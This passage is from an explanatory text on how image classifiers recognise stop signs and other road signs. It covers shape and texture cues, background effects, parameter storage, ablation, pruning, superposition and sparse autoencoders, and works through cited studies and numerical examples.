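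The pictures were also very different from ordinary stop signs, because the researchers had optimised them to be detected. The detector reported a stop sign in 54% of the pictures that lacked all four features, which suggests that its detections depended heavily on something other than the features in the table. The paper's text also contradicts the table. It states that removing shape and colour "significantly increases" the detector's recognition rate, but the table shows lower rates when either of these is removed than when any other single feature is. The table fits the paper's conclusion that detectors rely more on shape and colour, so the statement about increased recognition is probably a mistake.

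The only other evidence on outline and colour so far is the overexposed priority sign from the German contest, where the winning committee seemed to depend more on colour. Neither result is strong enough to rank the two cues for networks in general.

### Texture against shape

In 2019 Geirhos and colleagues argued that convolutional networks trained on ImageNet recognise objects mainly by texture, meaning surface patterns such as fur or bark, whereas people mainly use shape. They tested networks and people on images in which a program had given an object of one class the texture of another, such as an aeroplane with the texture of clocks. Networks tended to answer according to the texture ("clock"), and people according to the shape ("aeroplane").

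The claim became widely accepted. Hermann and colleagues repeat it and suggest that a network relying on texture might misclassify a hairless cat because the cat's wrinkly skin is more like an elephant's.

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues dispute it in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025). The textures in the 2019 pictures included colours and pieces of outline, so a network that answered "clock" might have recognised part of a clock's shape. The texture also covered the background, so it took up more area than the shape. And the people in the experiment answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have encouraged them to think about shape. A 2022 experiment by Tartaglini and colleagues, which Hermann and colleagues describe, supports the objection about area, because networks increasingly answered according to shape as the background texture became fainter.

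Burgert and colleagues also argue that putting cues in conflict is the wrong test. It shows which of two conflicting cues a network follows, but not how well the network would perform without one of them. For example, a network might call a blue octagon a parking sign and still recognise stop signs in black-and-white photographs.

They therefore weakened one cue at a time in 800 pictures from 16 everyday categories. They removed colour by converting the pictures to shades of grey, and reduced texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but mostly keeps strong edges. To disrupt shape, they cut each picture into square tiles and shuffled them. A 3 × 3 grid breaks up the *global shape*, or overall outline. The smaller tiles of a 6 × 6 grid also break up the *local shape*, or the contours of individual parts. Twenty people took the same test, seeing each picture for a fifth of a second and choosing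 from a list of words instead of icons.

The table shows how much of its original accuracy each network kept, along with the results for people. The two ResNet-50 networks have the same design but were trained differently.

| | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
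| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| Vision transformer | 93.0% | 63.6% | 92.1% | 97.7% |
| CLIP (trained to match pictures with text) | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

The basic ResNet-50 did far worse without local shape than with reduced texture. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks rely mainly on local shape, and that this may have looked like a reliance on texture in the 2019 experiment. The two ResNet-50 networks differed in how much they relied on local shape, so the design alone doesn't determine this reliance. CLIP came closest to the human results.

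The comparison is somewhat biased against texture. When Burgert and colleagues checked their methods, they found that this kind of smoothing left about 52% of the texture in a picture, by their measure, while shuffling a 6 × 6 grid left only about 18% of the shape. Some of the difference in the results may therefore be due to shuffling's stronger effect. Shuffling also adds false edges where the tiles meet. When the researchers suppressed two cues at once, networks did best with only shape left, worse with only texture, and very badly with only colour. This supports their conclusion, although these tests also removed some cues more thoroughly than others.

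The 16 categories don't include road signs, but the difference between local and global shape matters for an octagon. If a stop sign almost fills a picture, each slanted side spans a little less than a third of the picture's width. After a 3 × 3 shuffle, the four corner tiles therefore still contain one complete slanted side each, with an angle at both ends. All eight angles remain, but they no longer form an octagon. A network that checked only for 135-degree angles would still classify the picture as a stop sign, whereas the invented octagon detector described earlier would not, because it requires each edge to be in its proper place. A 6 × 6 grid also cuts the slanted sides into pieces. Testing a road sign network on both kinds of shuffled picture would help show whether it has learned the whole outline or only parts of it.

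Burgert and colleagues define texture as repetitive patterns and fine surface detail, and shape as contours and spatial arrangement, so the bars of a crosswalk fit both definitions. A filter that keeps strong edges would leave freshly painted bars largely intact, so recognising a crosswalk would probably count as using shape in their experiment, even if the network relied on texture.

The type of picture also affects which cues a network uses. Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks on aerial and satellite pictures, and found that smoothing the pictures reduced accuracy much more than it did for networks trained on ordinary photographs. Networks trained on medical pictures depended more on colour. A system that finds crosswalks from the air may therefore use different cues from one in a car.

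### How much the background contributes

Most early studies of backgrounds used ImageNet. *Noise or Signal* (2020) sorted pictures into nine broad classes, so random guessing would be right 11% of the time. Networks trained only on backgrounds classified about 40% to 50% of the original pictures correctly. This shows that backgrounds contain useful information, but not that a network uses it when the object is visible. To test that, the study placed objects on backgrounds from other pictures, either of the same class or of a random class. The difference in accuracy between the two is called the *background gap*. The study found that an unsuitable background could cause errors even when the object was in full view.

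*Time for a Background Check!* (2020) tested 32 networks by covering the object or by replacing the background with plain white or a texture. It found that backgrounds heavily influenced the networks' answers. According to the paper, a network may be using helpful context, as people do, or exploiting an accident of how the pictures were collected.

*Rethinking Global Average Pooling* (2026) still finds the effect. It lists ImageNet classes for which networks of several designs responded to the background almost 100% of the time, even when the object was covered. For "basketball", the networks appeared to respond to the players and the court, and for "bearskin", a tall fur hat, to military uniforms.

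The same paper reports a problem with covering objects. In one picture, a network responded to the background as "spider web" and to the animal as "garden spider". When the researchers covered the spider, the response to the background changed to "garden spider". This also happened when they put the same cover on a version of the picture with the spider already painted out, so in this one case the network was responding at least partly to the cover. This would be a serious problem for stop signs, because a cover that fits the sign exactly is also an octagon.

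For road signs, the best evidence comes from simulation. In *Measuring the Effect of Background on Classification and Feature Importance*, Sielemann, Barner and colleagues (2025) rendered six collections of German signs, each with 82 classes, 41,000 training pictures and 49,200 test pictures. In three collections, signs appeared where German traffic rules make them most likely, so a warning about wild animals had a natural background and a warning about children had an urban one. In the other three, the backgrounds were random. They also varied the camera angle, from straight ahead to strongly tilted.

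They trained three networks on each collection and measured the share of contributions to an answer that came from the sign itself. Their main method, Kernel SHAP, estimates each region's contribution by testing the network with different regions of the picture blanked out. The table shows the results for one network, ConvNeXt-Small, trained on signs seen from straight ahead.

| Training backgrounds | Share from the sign | Accuracy, likely backgrounds | Accuracy, random backgrounds |
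|---|---|---|---|
| Likely | 63.3% | 99.89% | 99.80% |
| Random | 65.9% | 99.88% | 99.83% |

Training with likely backgrounds made the network depend slightly more on the surroundings but hardly affected accuracy. The largest drop was for a smaller network, ConvNeXt-Tiny, which scored 99.86% on likely backgrounds and 99.75% on random ones, or about 69 and 123 errors in 49,200 pictures. Learned backgrounds don't explain all of the drop, because the same network trained on random backgrounds also scored slightly lower on random backgrounds (99.80%) than on likely ones (99.85%).

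Even with random backgrounds, which carried no information about the class, about a third of the contributions came from outside the sign. One likely reason is that a sign's edge is visible only against its surroundings, so a network that uses the outline has to respond to pixels on both sides of the edge. Sielemann and colleagues tested this by training networks on signs of a single shape, where the outline does not help tell the classes apart. The share of contributions from the sign rose from 58% to 66% for triangular signs, and it also rose for circular and rectangular signs. This fits the explanation, but these networks had only 25 classes to distinguish instead of 82, which may also have affected the result.

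The figures also depend on the attribution method. For a ResNet-50 trained with random backgrounds and no camera tilt, Kernel SHAP attributed 74% of the contributions to the sign, while GradCAM attributed 92%. For the ConvNeXt-Small in the table, GradCAM reversed the order, attributing a higher share to the sign after training on likely backgrounds. The earlier estimates of the sign's share by Sielemann and colleagues therefore don't measure exactly how much a network relies on the scenery. Some of the remaining share may come from the sign's outline.

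Sielemann and colleagues argue that attention to the background isn't a fault in itself. When they tested networks on signs with likely backgrounds, those trained on such backgrounds did slightly but consistently better than the others. However, their datasets distinguish only between towns and countryside, and the sign is large in every picture. A detector that searches a whole street has more background to use, and a junction with a stop line is a much better clue to where a stop sign will be than a row of houses. Using the junction could help a network recognise a faded sign or one half hidden by leaves, but it could also make the network more likely to miss a stop sign on the side of a school bus, or one that a construction worker is holding up in the middle of a straight road.

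## Parameters: where the learned association is stored

Two networks with the same design can rely on different cues if their parameters have different values. This was true of the two ResNet-50 networks that Burgert and colleagues tested. The *resnet50* page in the documentation of PyTorch, a widely used software library, lists two sets of values for this network. Each set contains 25,557,032 numbers in a file of 97.8 megabytes, or about four bytes per number. With one set the network classifies 76.1% of ImageNet pictures correctly, and with the other 80.9%.

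The file contains no activations, because the network recomputes them for each picture. In the training example, the file would contain the red detector's final weights of 0.25, 0.05 and −0.025, but not its activation of 0.175 for the stop sign's pixel. A network has no activations while it is switched off, but it can still recognise a stop sign when it is switched on again. So whatever it has learned about stop signs must be in its parameters, together with the design that determines how they combine.

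### From thousands of parameters to billions

The road sign network that Hadad and colleagues searched for circuits is small, with 272,907 parameters. Its first layer has 16 filters, each with 3 × 3 × 3 weights and a bias, which makes 448 parameters. The second layer has 4,640. A layer that connects 2,048 values to 128 units has 262,272, and the final layer, which covers 43 classes, has 5,547.

The layer with 128 units has 96% of these parameters, but that doesn't make it the most important layer. The first layer's 448 parameters produce 16,384 activations for every picture, because each filter slides over 32 × 32 positions. All 43 classes depend on these activations.

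Other networks are far larger:

| Network | Task | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Hadad's road sign network | 43 types of German sign | 273,000 |
| MobileNetV3-small | Road signs in Pakistan | 2.54 million |
| ResNet-50 | 1,000 ImageNet classes | 25.6 million |
| DINOv2 | General-purpose picture features | 1.1 billion |
| DINOv3 | General-purpose picture features | 6.7 billion |
| Alpamayo-R1-10B | Driving | 11.1 billion |

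Recognising stop signs doesn't take billions of parameters. The MobileNet classifier in *Edge Deployable Lightweight Framework for Real-Time Driver Safety System* (2026) got 97.83% of its test pictures right. The parameters don't have to be precise either. *A Low-cost and Ultra-lightweight Binary Neural Network for Traffic Signal Recognition* (Xiao, 2025) reports up to 97.64% accuracy on the German benchmark with a binary network, whose weights can each take only two values. Its parameters need a tenth of the storage of the full-precision version, and it loses less than one percentage point of accuracy.

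The largest networks do more than recognise objects. Alpamayo, a family of driving models from NVIDIA, takes in pictures from several cameras, writes out its reasoning in words, and plans a path for the car. According to *OOM-Free Alpamayo via CPU-GPU Memory Swapping for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), the part of Alpamayo-R1-10B that first processes the pictures has 576 million parameters, about 5% of the total. Most of the rest belong to a language model, and 2.3 billion belong to the part that plans the path.

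DINOv3, a model from Meta, turns each picture into a summary of 4,096 numbers. Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *DINOv3*, trained it without labels, mostly on a selection from about 17 billion pictures posted on Instagram, so it has no class for stop signs or anything else. To recognise stop signs with it, one can leave its 6.7 billion parameters unchanged and train a single unit, with 4,096 weights and a bias, on the summary. The association between picture and label is then stored only in those 4,097 parameters, or 0.00006% of the total, though they would be useless without the others.

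### One class in ResNet-50

The same division exists in an ordinary classifier, where labels have shaped all the parameters. *Identification of Star Clusters in M31 from PAndAS Images* (2025), which uses ResNet-50, lists the network's layers. The last convolutional layers produce 2,048 maps of 7 × 7 activations. The network averages each map to a single number, and the final layer turns the 2,048 averages into 1,000 class scores.

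Suppose that one of the thousand classes had been "stop sign". Its score would be

s = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + w₂₀₄₈a₂₀₄₈ + b

where the a's are the averaged activations. The 2,048 weights and the bias form one row of the final layer, and no other class uses them. That is 2,049 parameters out of 25,557,032, or 0.008%. All thousand rows together have 2,049,000, about 8%. The other 92% serve every class.

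If we delete the row, the network can no longer answer "stop sign" and gives the picture some other label. But every activation before the final layer is exactly what it was, so any detectors for red paint or slanted corners still respond to the sign. To restore the answer, we would only have to train 2,049 parameters on labelled pictures. (Setting the row to zero is not quite the same as deleting it. The class would then score 0 for every picture, and would win whenever all the other scores were negative.)

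Suppose we keep the row and replace all the parameters in the layers before it with random numbers. The row still puts a large weight on, say, the 700th activation, but that activation no longer has anything to do with red paint or corners. The row ties the label to certain features, and the shared parameters produce those features.

It's much harder to say which of the shared parameters belong to stop signs. Each picture of a stop sign in the training set changed many of them slightly, as did the pictures of every other class. The theorem of Boix-Adsera and colleagues describes a finished layer's weights as a sum of contributions from the training examples, but the network stores only the total.

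### Why no single parameter means "octagon"

The invented octagon detector had eight weights of 1, one for each side, and a bias of −6. None of these nine numbers represents an octagon by itself. A square detector could also have a weight of 1 on a horizontal edge at the top, and any unit could have a bias of −6.

Changing one of the numbers confirms this. If the weight for the top edge becomes 0, an octagon gives 7 − 6 = 1 instead of 2, a weaker response, as when leaves covered one side of the sign. If the bias becomes 0 instead, the unit responds to an octagon with 8, to a circle with 5.6 and to a square with 4. It then detects edges in general, even though all eight weights are unchanged. The original unit detects octagons because of how the nine numbers combine, and because each input comes from a detector for the right kind of edge in the right place. The parameters of those edge detectors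 are just as necessary, and they also help detect other shapes.

Different parameters can also produce the same behaviour. Suppose we triple the unit's eight weights and its bias, and divide the weight that connects it to the next layer by three. An octagon now gives 24 − 18 = 6, the next layer receives a third of that, and the result is the same as before. This works for any ReLU unit and any positive factor. In a simple layered network, we can also swap two units in a layer if we move all their incoming and outgoing weights with them. Countless lists of parameters therefore produce exactly the same answers, so we can't interpret a weight of 0.3 at a certain place in the file without the other numbers.

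### One unit per concept, or everything everywhere

Even if a parameter can't stand for a concept, a unit can. At one extreme, called *local* storage, a network would have one unit for each concept. Removing the stop sign unit would make the network unable to recognise stop signs but leave everything else intact. The opposite extreme is a form of *distributed* storage in which every unit would contribute a little to every concept, so removing a few units would slightly weaken recognition of every concept.

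*Ablation*, which means switching off part of a network to see what it contributed, can test both predictions. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) switched off single units and measured how much accuracy fell, both overall and for each class. Overall accuracy usually changed little, but accuracy on some classes fell a lot, which fits neither prediction.

Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, did this in more detail. Their network was a VGG-16 trained to sort pictures into 365 kinds of scene, such as ski resorts and airfields. Its last convolutional layer has 512 channels, which they call units, and they removed units by setting their output to zero, without retraining the network. To find out which units mattered for a class, they removed each one separately and measured how much worse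 the network recognised that class in the training pictures. They then removed groups of units and tested the network on pictures it hadn't been trained on.

The table gives the results for "ski resort". The middle column is accuracy at telling ski resorts from all other scenes, where guessing gives 50%. The last column is accuracy at choosing among all 365 classes, where guessing gives 0.27%.

| Units removed (of 512) | Ski resort or not | All 365 classes |
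|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 4 most important | 64.0% | not given |
| The 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| All except the 20 most important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The other classes followed the same pattern. Removing the 20 most important units for a class reduced accuracy on that class to 53.0% on average, close to guessing. Removing the other 492 lowered accuracy by only 3.6 percentage points on average.

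In this layer, 4% of the units carry most of what the network needs for one class, so the information isn't spread evenly across all of them. The result doesn't support one unit per concept either. According to Network Dissection, the four most important units for ski resorts match snow, mountains, houses and trees, and trees are useful for recognising many other scenes. The units that best matched a nameable concept tended to matter to many classes.

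The last column contains further evidence of sharing. Ski resorts are one of 365 classes, so misclassifying every ski resort could lower overall accuracy by only 0.27 points. The actual drop was 0.7 points, so more than half of it must have come from other scenes.

The study's best evidence for local storage is a unit that detects aeroplanes, although the network never had "aeroplane" as a label. Bau and colleagues applied a simple threshold to this unit alone to identify aeroplanes in ImageNet pictures, and it was right 85.6% of the time on a balanced test. But it was still wrong about one time in seven, and "aeroplane" was one of the concepts that matched more than one unit.

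Hadad and colleagues point out that setting units to zero may give later layers combinations of activations that never occurred in training, so some of the damage could come from unfamiliar input rather than missing information. That is unlikely to explain the ski resort result, because setting 492 units to zero did much less harm than setting the right 20 to zero.

For road signs, the closest evidence comes from the circuits that Hadad and colleagues found, each for a single type of sign. The circuits kept an average of about 29 of the network's 48 filters, so any two circuits of that size must share at least ten. Different signs therefore share a much larger fraction of this network than scenes seem to share of VGG-16's last convolutional layer. One reason may be that a network with only 48 filters has little room for specialisation. The test is also stricter, because a circuit has to match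 the full network's score, not just give the right answer.

### Pruning

Engineers remove parts of networks to make them smaller and faster. This is called *pruning*, and it also gives some indication of how much of a network is necessary.

Pruning can select units to remove by estimating how much the loss would rise without each one. *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (Kim, Son and colleagues, 2026) uses a method called Taylor importance, which multiplies a unit's activation by the slope of the loss with respect to that activation, then averages the absolute value of the product over many examples. Suppose the octagon detector has an activation of 2 and connects to the "stop sign" score with a weight of 1, and the network gives a stop sign a probability of 0.9. The slope of the loss is 0.9 − 1 = −0.1, so the estimated rise is 2 × 0.1 = 0.2. Removing the unit would lower the probability to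 0.55 and raise the loss by about 0.49. The estimate is too low because the slope gets steeper as the score falls, but one backward pass gives estimates for every unit at once.

Kim and colleagues applied this to Alpamayo-1.5-10B, using 100 short driving clips. In the part that plans the path, the lowest-ranked 90% of the units in the MLP blocks accounted for only 1.8% of the total importance. Removing 93.75% of these units hardly changed the error in the predicted paths. Together with pruning in the language model, this eliminated 39.4% of all the parameters without retraining, and the smaller model ran 1.37 times as fast.

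Fewer of the language model's parameters could be removed without harm, because they both produce the written reasoning and supply the information for planning the path. Kim and colleagues ranked the units separately for each task. The rankings were similar up to layer 21 of 36 and then diverged. ResNet-50 has a comparable structure, with shared layers first and separate rows for each class at the end. Pruning by only one task's ranking damaged the other task, so Kim and colleagues kept any unit that ranked high for either. After they removed 24% of the whole model's parameters, it kept 94% of its original score on a test of questions about driving scenes. At 30%, the written reasoning collapsed under every other method they compared.

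So a large share of a network's parameters can be unnecessary for passing its tests, but they may still store learned information. If a network contains two copies of an octagon detector, removing either one does little harm, and each may look unimportant when measured alone. The importance estimate also depends on the examples. If none of the 100 clips showed a stop sign on the side of a school bus, a unit that mattered only for such signs would have an estimated importance close to zero, and removing it would not noticeably change the average error over ordinary drives.

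*Distillation* can also transfer what a network has learned to a different set of parameters, by training a small network to reproduce the outputs of a large one. Siméoni and colleagues distilled DINOv3 into several smaller networks. One of them has about 300 million parameters, less than a twentieth as many as the original, and came close to the original's performance on a variety of tasks.

### Splitting the parameters into components

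Ablation and pruning usually remove whole units, filters or attention heads, but these may not be the natural parts of what a network has learned. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, note that a network's parameters are one long list of numbers with no obvious division into parts. *Parameter decomposition* tries to find a division by writing the list as a sum of components, each as long as the list itself, so that a single weight can be split between components.

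Bushnaq and colleagues look for components with four properties:

- They add up to the network's actual parameters.
- As few as possible are necessary for any one input.
- The network still gives the same output when any combination of the unnecessary ones is missing.
- Each is as simple as possible.

In practice they split each layer's table of weights, W, into *rank-one* pieces. Such a piece responds to a single pattern of inputs, V, and adds a single pattern, U, to the outputs:

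W ≈ U₁V₁ᵀ + U₂V₂ᵀ + U₃V₃ᵀ + …

A tiny invented layer shows why the split isn't obvious. It has two inputs, "red" and "octagonal", and two units, each of which doubles one input. Here are two ways to split its four weights:

```
2  0     2  0     0  0
0  2  =  0  0  +  0  2

2  0     1  1     1 -1
0  2  =  1  1  +  -1 1
```

For a stop sign, both inputs are 1. The upper split needs both pieces, because each provides the activation of one unit. The lower split needs only the piece full of ones, which gives both units an activation of 2. The other piece gives 1 − 1 = 0. For a red no-entry sign, the inputs are 1 and 0, so the upper split needs one piece and the lower split needs two. If every red sign in the pictures is an octagon and every octagon is red, the lower split needs fewer pieces. So the natural parts of a network may depend on the pictures as well as on the weights.

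Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) introduced the approach in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, using toy models and components that were each as large as the whole network. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) reduced the computation needed by using rank-one components. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) applied the approach to GPT-2-small, an early language model from OpenAI, and found components for concepts such as "golf" and "basketball".

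Bushnaq and colleagues then decomposed a complete language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. Their method searches for the combination of unnecessary pieces whose removal does the most damage, rather than removing them at random, and trains the pieces to withstand it. Many of the resulting pieces had a recognisable role. In the attention layers, a piece typically extended over several heads, so removing one head at a time would not have isolated it. The researchers also traced how pieces work together to close brackets or choose between "his" and "her", and edited some by hand to change how the model predicts words about emotions.

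There appears to be no published decomposition of this kind for an image classifier. Size is probably not the obstacle, since the language model has more than twice as many parameters as ResNet-50, and Bushnaq and colleagues expect the method to work on any design. Researchers could use it on a road sign network to test whether the parameters that connect red octagons to the "stop sign" score form a part that can be removed without affecting how the network recognises no-entry signs. Bushnaq and colleagues describe the components the method finds as candidates for a network's true mechanisms, and add in a footnote that this assumes networks larger than toy models have such mechanisms at all.

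## Directions in activity: how many concepts share the same neurons

Parameter decomposition looks for meaningful parts in a network's fixed parameters. Far more research looks for them in the activations. Individual units are the obvious parts to examine there, but some have several unrelated roles. Researchers call these units *polysemantic*. For example, some units in InceptionV1 respond to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, so we can't tell which one a picture shows just from knowing that such a unit is active.

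When a unit responds to more than one concept, the other units in the layer may help show which is present. Suppose that, before any ReLU, red paint gives two units the activations (1, 1) and an octagonal outline gives them (1, −1). Each unit alone is ambiguous; the first, for example, responds equally to both cues. But half the sum of the two activations is 1 for red and 0 for octagonal, and half the difference is 0 for red and 1 for octagonal. A red octagon gives (2, 0), from which the same calculations recover 1 and 1, showing that both cues are present.

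### Directions and probes

Half the sum of the two activations is a weighted sum with direction (0.5, 0.5). For activations a and direction v, we can write a weighted sum as v · a.

To find a direction for a concept, researchers often train a *linear probe*. They run labelled pictures through a finished network, record the activations of one layer, and train a single unit to predict the label from them:

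p = 1 / (1 + e^−(v · a + b))

Here p is the predicted probability that the concept is present. Training changes the probe's weights v and bias b by the same rule as for the single stop sign unit, but does not change the network. If we scale v to length 1 and treat it as the network's direction for the concept, we call it a *concept activation vector*.

A successful probe shows that a weighted sum can extract information about the concept from the layer, but not that the network uses this information. Suppose one unit carries "red", another carries "octagonal", and the "stop sign" score is 2 × octagonal. A probe with the weights (1, 0) detects red perfectly, but the score doesn't depend on red. We can check this by taking the dot product of the score's gradient, (0, 2), and the concept activation vector, (1, 0). It is 0, so a small change in the "red" direction doesn't affect the score.

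A probe may also detect the wrong concept. In the German benchmark, every octagon has the word STOP on it, so a probe for "octagonal" could score well by detecting the lettering. For this reason, Dankworth and colleagues trained their probes on artificial signs with recombined cues. A probe with thousands of weights can usually separate a hundred training pictures even if their labels are random, so only its accuracy on new pictures counts.

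Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of the field, grade claims about features on a scale with six levels. A successful probe supports a claim near the bottom. Claims near the top require researchers to change the feature and measure how the network's behaviour changes. One way is to subtract the direction from the activations:

a′ = a − (v · a)v

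This leaves a′ with no component in direction v. Żukowska and colleagues did something similar when they subtracted the direction associated with written text from the signals in their circuits. The subtraction also weakens any other features whose directions overlap v.

### Three cues in two units

A layer with 2,048 units has room for only 2,048 perpendicular directions. *Superposition* means that a network represents more features than this by giving them overlapping directions. This can explain polysemantic units, but it isn't the only explanation. In the example with red and octagonal, the two directions are perpendicular, and both units are polysemantic only because the directions don't line up with the units. Shi and colleagues therefore define superposition by the overlap between directions and by whether a *decoder*, a procedure for reading the features back, can still recover them.

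Suppose a layer has to store three cues, red, octagonal and striped, in two units. It can give them vectors of length 1 that are 120 degrees apart:

- red: (1, 0)
- octagonal: (−0.5, 0.87)
- striped: (−0.5, −0.87)

The layer's activity is the sum of the vectors for the cues that are present. To read out a cue, we multiply the activity by the cue's vector. If only red is present, the activity is (1, 0), and the three readouts are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. The two negative numbers are *interference*, caused by the overlap. A ReLU removes them and leaves 1, 0, 0, which is correct. The readout is also correct when either of the other two cues is present alone.

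A red octagon gives (1, 0) + (−0.5, 0.87) = (0.5, 0.87). The readouts are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, which the ReLU changes to 0.5, 0.5 and 0. The readouts for red and octagonal are both positive, but at half strength. If all three cues are present, the vectors add up to (0, 0), and the layer's activity is the same as when none are present.

How well this works depends on how often cues occur together. When two cues are present, each readout is 0.5 too low, so the squared error is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. When all three are present, the error is 3. If each cue is present with probability p, independently of the others, the average error is

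1.5p² + 1.5p³

The alternative is to give red and octagonal one unit each and drop striped. That layer makes an error of 1 whenever stripes are present, so its average error is p. For p = 0.1, the average error is 0.0165 with overlapping directions and 0.1 without. Overlapping directions give a lower average error as long as p is below about 0.46.

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained small networks on this kind of task, and the networks found such arrangements themselves. In Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner (2026), in *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders*, the calculation is

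x′ = φ(WᵀWx)

where x lists the values of the features, W has one column for each feature's vector, and φ is the function applied to the readouts. In the example, WᵀW has 1 along its diagonal and −0.5 everywhere else, and φ is the ReLU.

Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner proved how much superposition can help when φ is an odd power, such as the cube, instead of a ReLU. They measured how much a layer with d units can reduce the error compared with storing nothing. Without overlap, the reduction is at most proportional to pd. With overlap and the power m, it can reach the order of pdᵐ if p is at most about 1/dᵐ. For example, with ten units and the cube, overlap can make the reduction roughly a hundred times as large, ignoring constant factors, if each feature is present in at most about one input in a thousand. Overlap gives no such advantage if φ does nothing and the readouts are plain weighted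 sums.

Their main theorem assumes that features occur independently, but the cues of a stop sign don't. Red, eight sides and the word STOP almost always appear together, and the 120-degree arrangement handles such features badly. Elhage and colleagues tested correlated features and found that their networks tended to give them perpendicular directions when there was room. Otherwise, the networks put them side by side and sometimes merged them into one direction. Features that seldom occurred together tended to get opposite directions, where interference does the least harm.

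Merging concepts can cause errors that may not show up on the training pictures. Suppose red and octagonal share the vector (0.71, 0) and striped has (0, 1). A stop sign gives the activity (1.41, 0), and both of its cues correctly read out at about 1. But a round no-entry sign gives (0.71, 0), so red and octagonal both read out at 0.5 instead of 1 and 0. If training never includes a red sign that isn't octagonal, keeping the two apart doesn't reduce the loss.

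### Reading back more than a ReLU can

The activity of a red octagon, (0.5, 0.87), contains more information than the half-strength readouts capture. If no cue can have a negative value, the only combinations that produce this activity are red 1 and octagonal 1, or the same with an equal amount added to all three cues. A decoder that chooses the combination with the fewest cues therefore recovers red and octagonal at full strength.

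Shi and colleagues review results on how much the choice of decoder affects the number of units needed. If a decoder uses only weighted sums and has to recover every combination of features, that number grows nearly with the square of the number of features present at once. If the decoder searches for the sparsest combination, it grows only in proportion to the number of features present, apart from a logarithmic factor. These results assume that the decoder is given the features' directions, but in a trained network researchers have to estimate them from the activations.

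### Sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders, which Järve and colleagues used to follow features during training, estimate these directions without labels. Such an autoencoder first computes how strongly each candidate feature is present, then rebuilds the activations from those values:

f = ReLU(Ea + c)

â = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_m d_m + b

Here a is the list of activations from one layer, E contains the encoder's weights, c and b are biases, f₁ to f_m are the feature activations, and d₁ to d_m are the learned directions. The number of features, m, is usually several times the number of units. Training minimises

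‖a − â‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + f_m)

The first part is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second penalises active features, so that the autoencoder reconstructs each input from only a few of them, and λ sets the penalty's weight. The directions normally have a fixed length of 1. Otherwise the autoencoder could avoid the penalty by making the feature activations tiny and the directions long.

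The penalty also makes the feature activations too small. If the correct value is 1 and no other feature is involved, training minimises (1 − f)² + λf, which is smallest at f = 1 − λ/2. Many newer autoencoders drop the penalty and keep the k largest feature activations, setting the rest to zero.

A sparse autoencoder can adapt to the combinations in its training data because its encoder weights can differ from the learned directions. Suppose the encoder has no biases and uses the weights (1, 0.58) for red, (0, 1.15) for octagonal and (−1, −0.58) for striped. The table compares its results with those of the simple readout, in the order red, octagonal, striped.

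| Cues present | Simple readout after ReLU | Adapted encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Any one cue | correct | correct |
| Red and octagonal | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 1, 1, 0 |
| Red and striped | 0.5, 0, 0.5 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Octagonal and striped | 0, 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0, 1 |

This encoder recovers both cues of a red octagon in full, but recovers neither red nor striped when those two occur together. This tradeoff is worthwhile if the training pictures contain stop signs and hardly any red stripes.

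The penalty can also lead the autoencoder to combine concepts that this layer stores separately. If the autoencoder explains a red octagon with one feature for red and another for octagonal, the penalty is 1 + 1 = 2 times λ. The vector (0.5, 0.87) has a length of 1, so using a single "red octagon" feature in that direction reduces the penalty to λ. Training therefore favours the combined feature if the two cues nearly always appear together.

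### Steering a network with the features

A feature that an autoencoder finds may describe the activations well without affecting the network's answer. Researchers test whether a feature affects the answer by *steering*, or setting the feature to a chosen value while the network runs. Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) steered CLIP in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*. One of their autoencoders had 49,152 features for a layer whose activations are lists of 768 numbers.

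They set one feature at a time to a very high value in every patch and measured how CLIP's probabilities changed over a vocabulary of 5,000 words. Their score is near 1 if all the probability moves to one word, and near 1/n if it spreads evenly over n words. They counted a feature as steerable if it scored above 0.1, which corresponds to an even spread over fewer than ten words. Of the 12,000 features they sampled, 1,322 were steerable, including about a hundred that moved nearly all the probability to a single word, such as "dragon". The other features may have no effect on the output, may work only in combination, or may stand for something that isn't in the vocabulary.

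Joseph and colleagues report that they could steer about 550 of the 5,000 concepts using features, compared with about 50 using single units. But they sampled a quarter of each, which is about 12,000 features and only 192 units. That is one concept for every 22 features, compared with one for every four units. The autoencoder therefore reaches more concepts because it has far more features than there are units, and not because a random feature is more likely to be steerable than a random unit.

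Switching features off gave mixed results. The researchers tried to remove the influence of misleading backgrounds, using pictures of water birds and land birds, some of them on the wrong background. They switched off the features that were more active for water backgrounds. This raised accuracy on the worst group of pictures from 22.4% to 24.6% at best. A looser rule for choosing features, which allowed some loss of accuracy on other groups, raised it to 36.6%, still below the 50% expected from guessing.

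Joseph and colleagues had more success with written words. Switching off 495 features, about 1% of the list, raised accuracy on three collections of pictures with misleading text from 66% to 72%, 63% to 67%, and 54% to 79%. Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures fell by 0.7 percentage points. An existing method that adds a learned prefix to the class names scored 73%, 66% and 83% on the same three collections. The autoencoder alone therefore beat it only on the second, by one point, although Joseph and colleagues describe their result as better than the state of the art. Using both methods together matched or beat each of them on all three.

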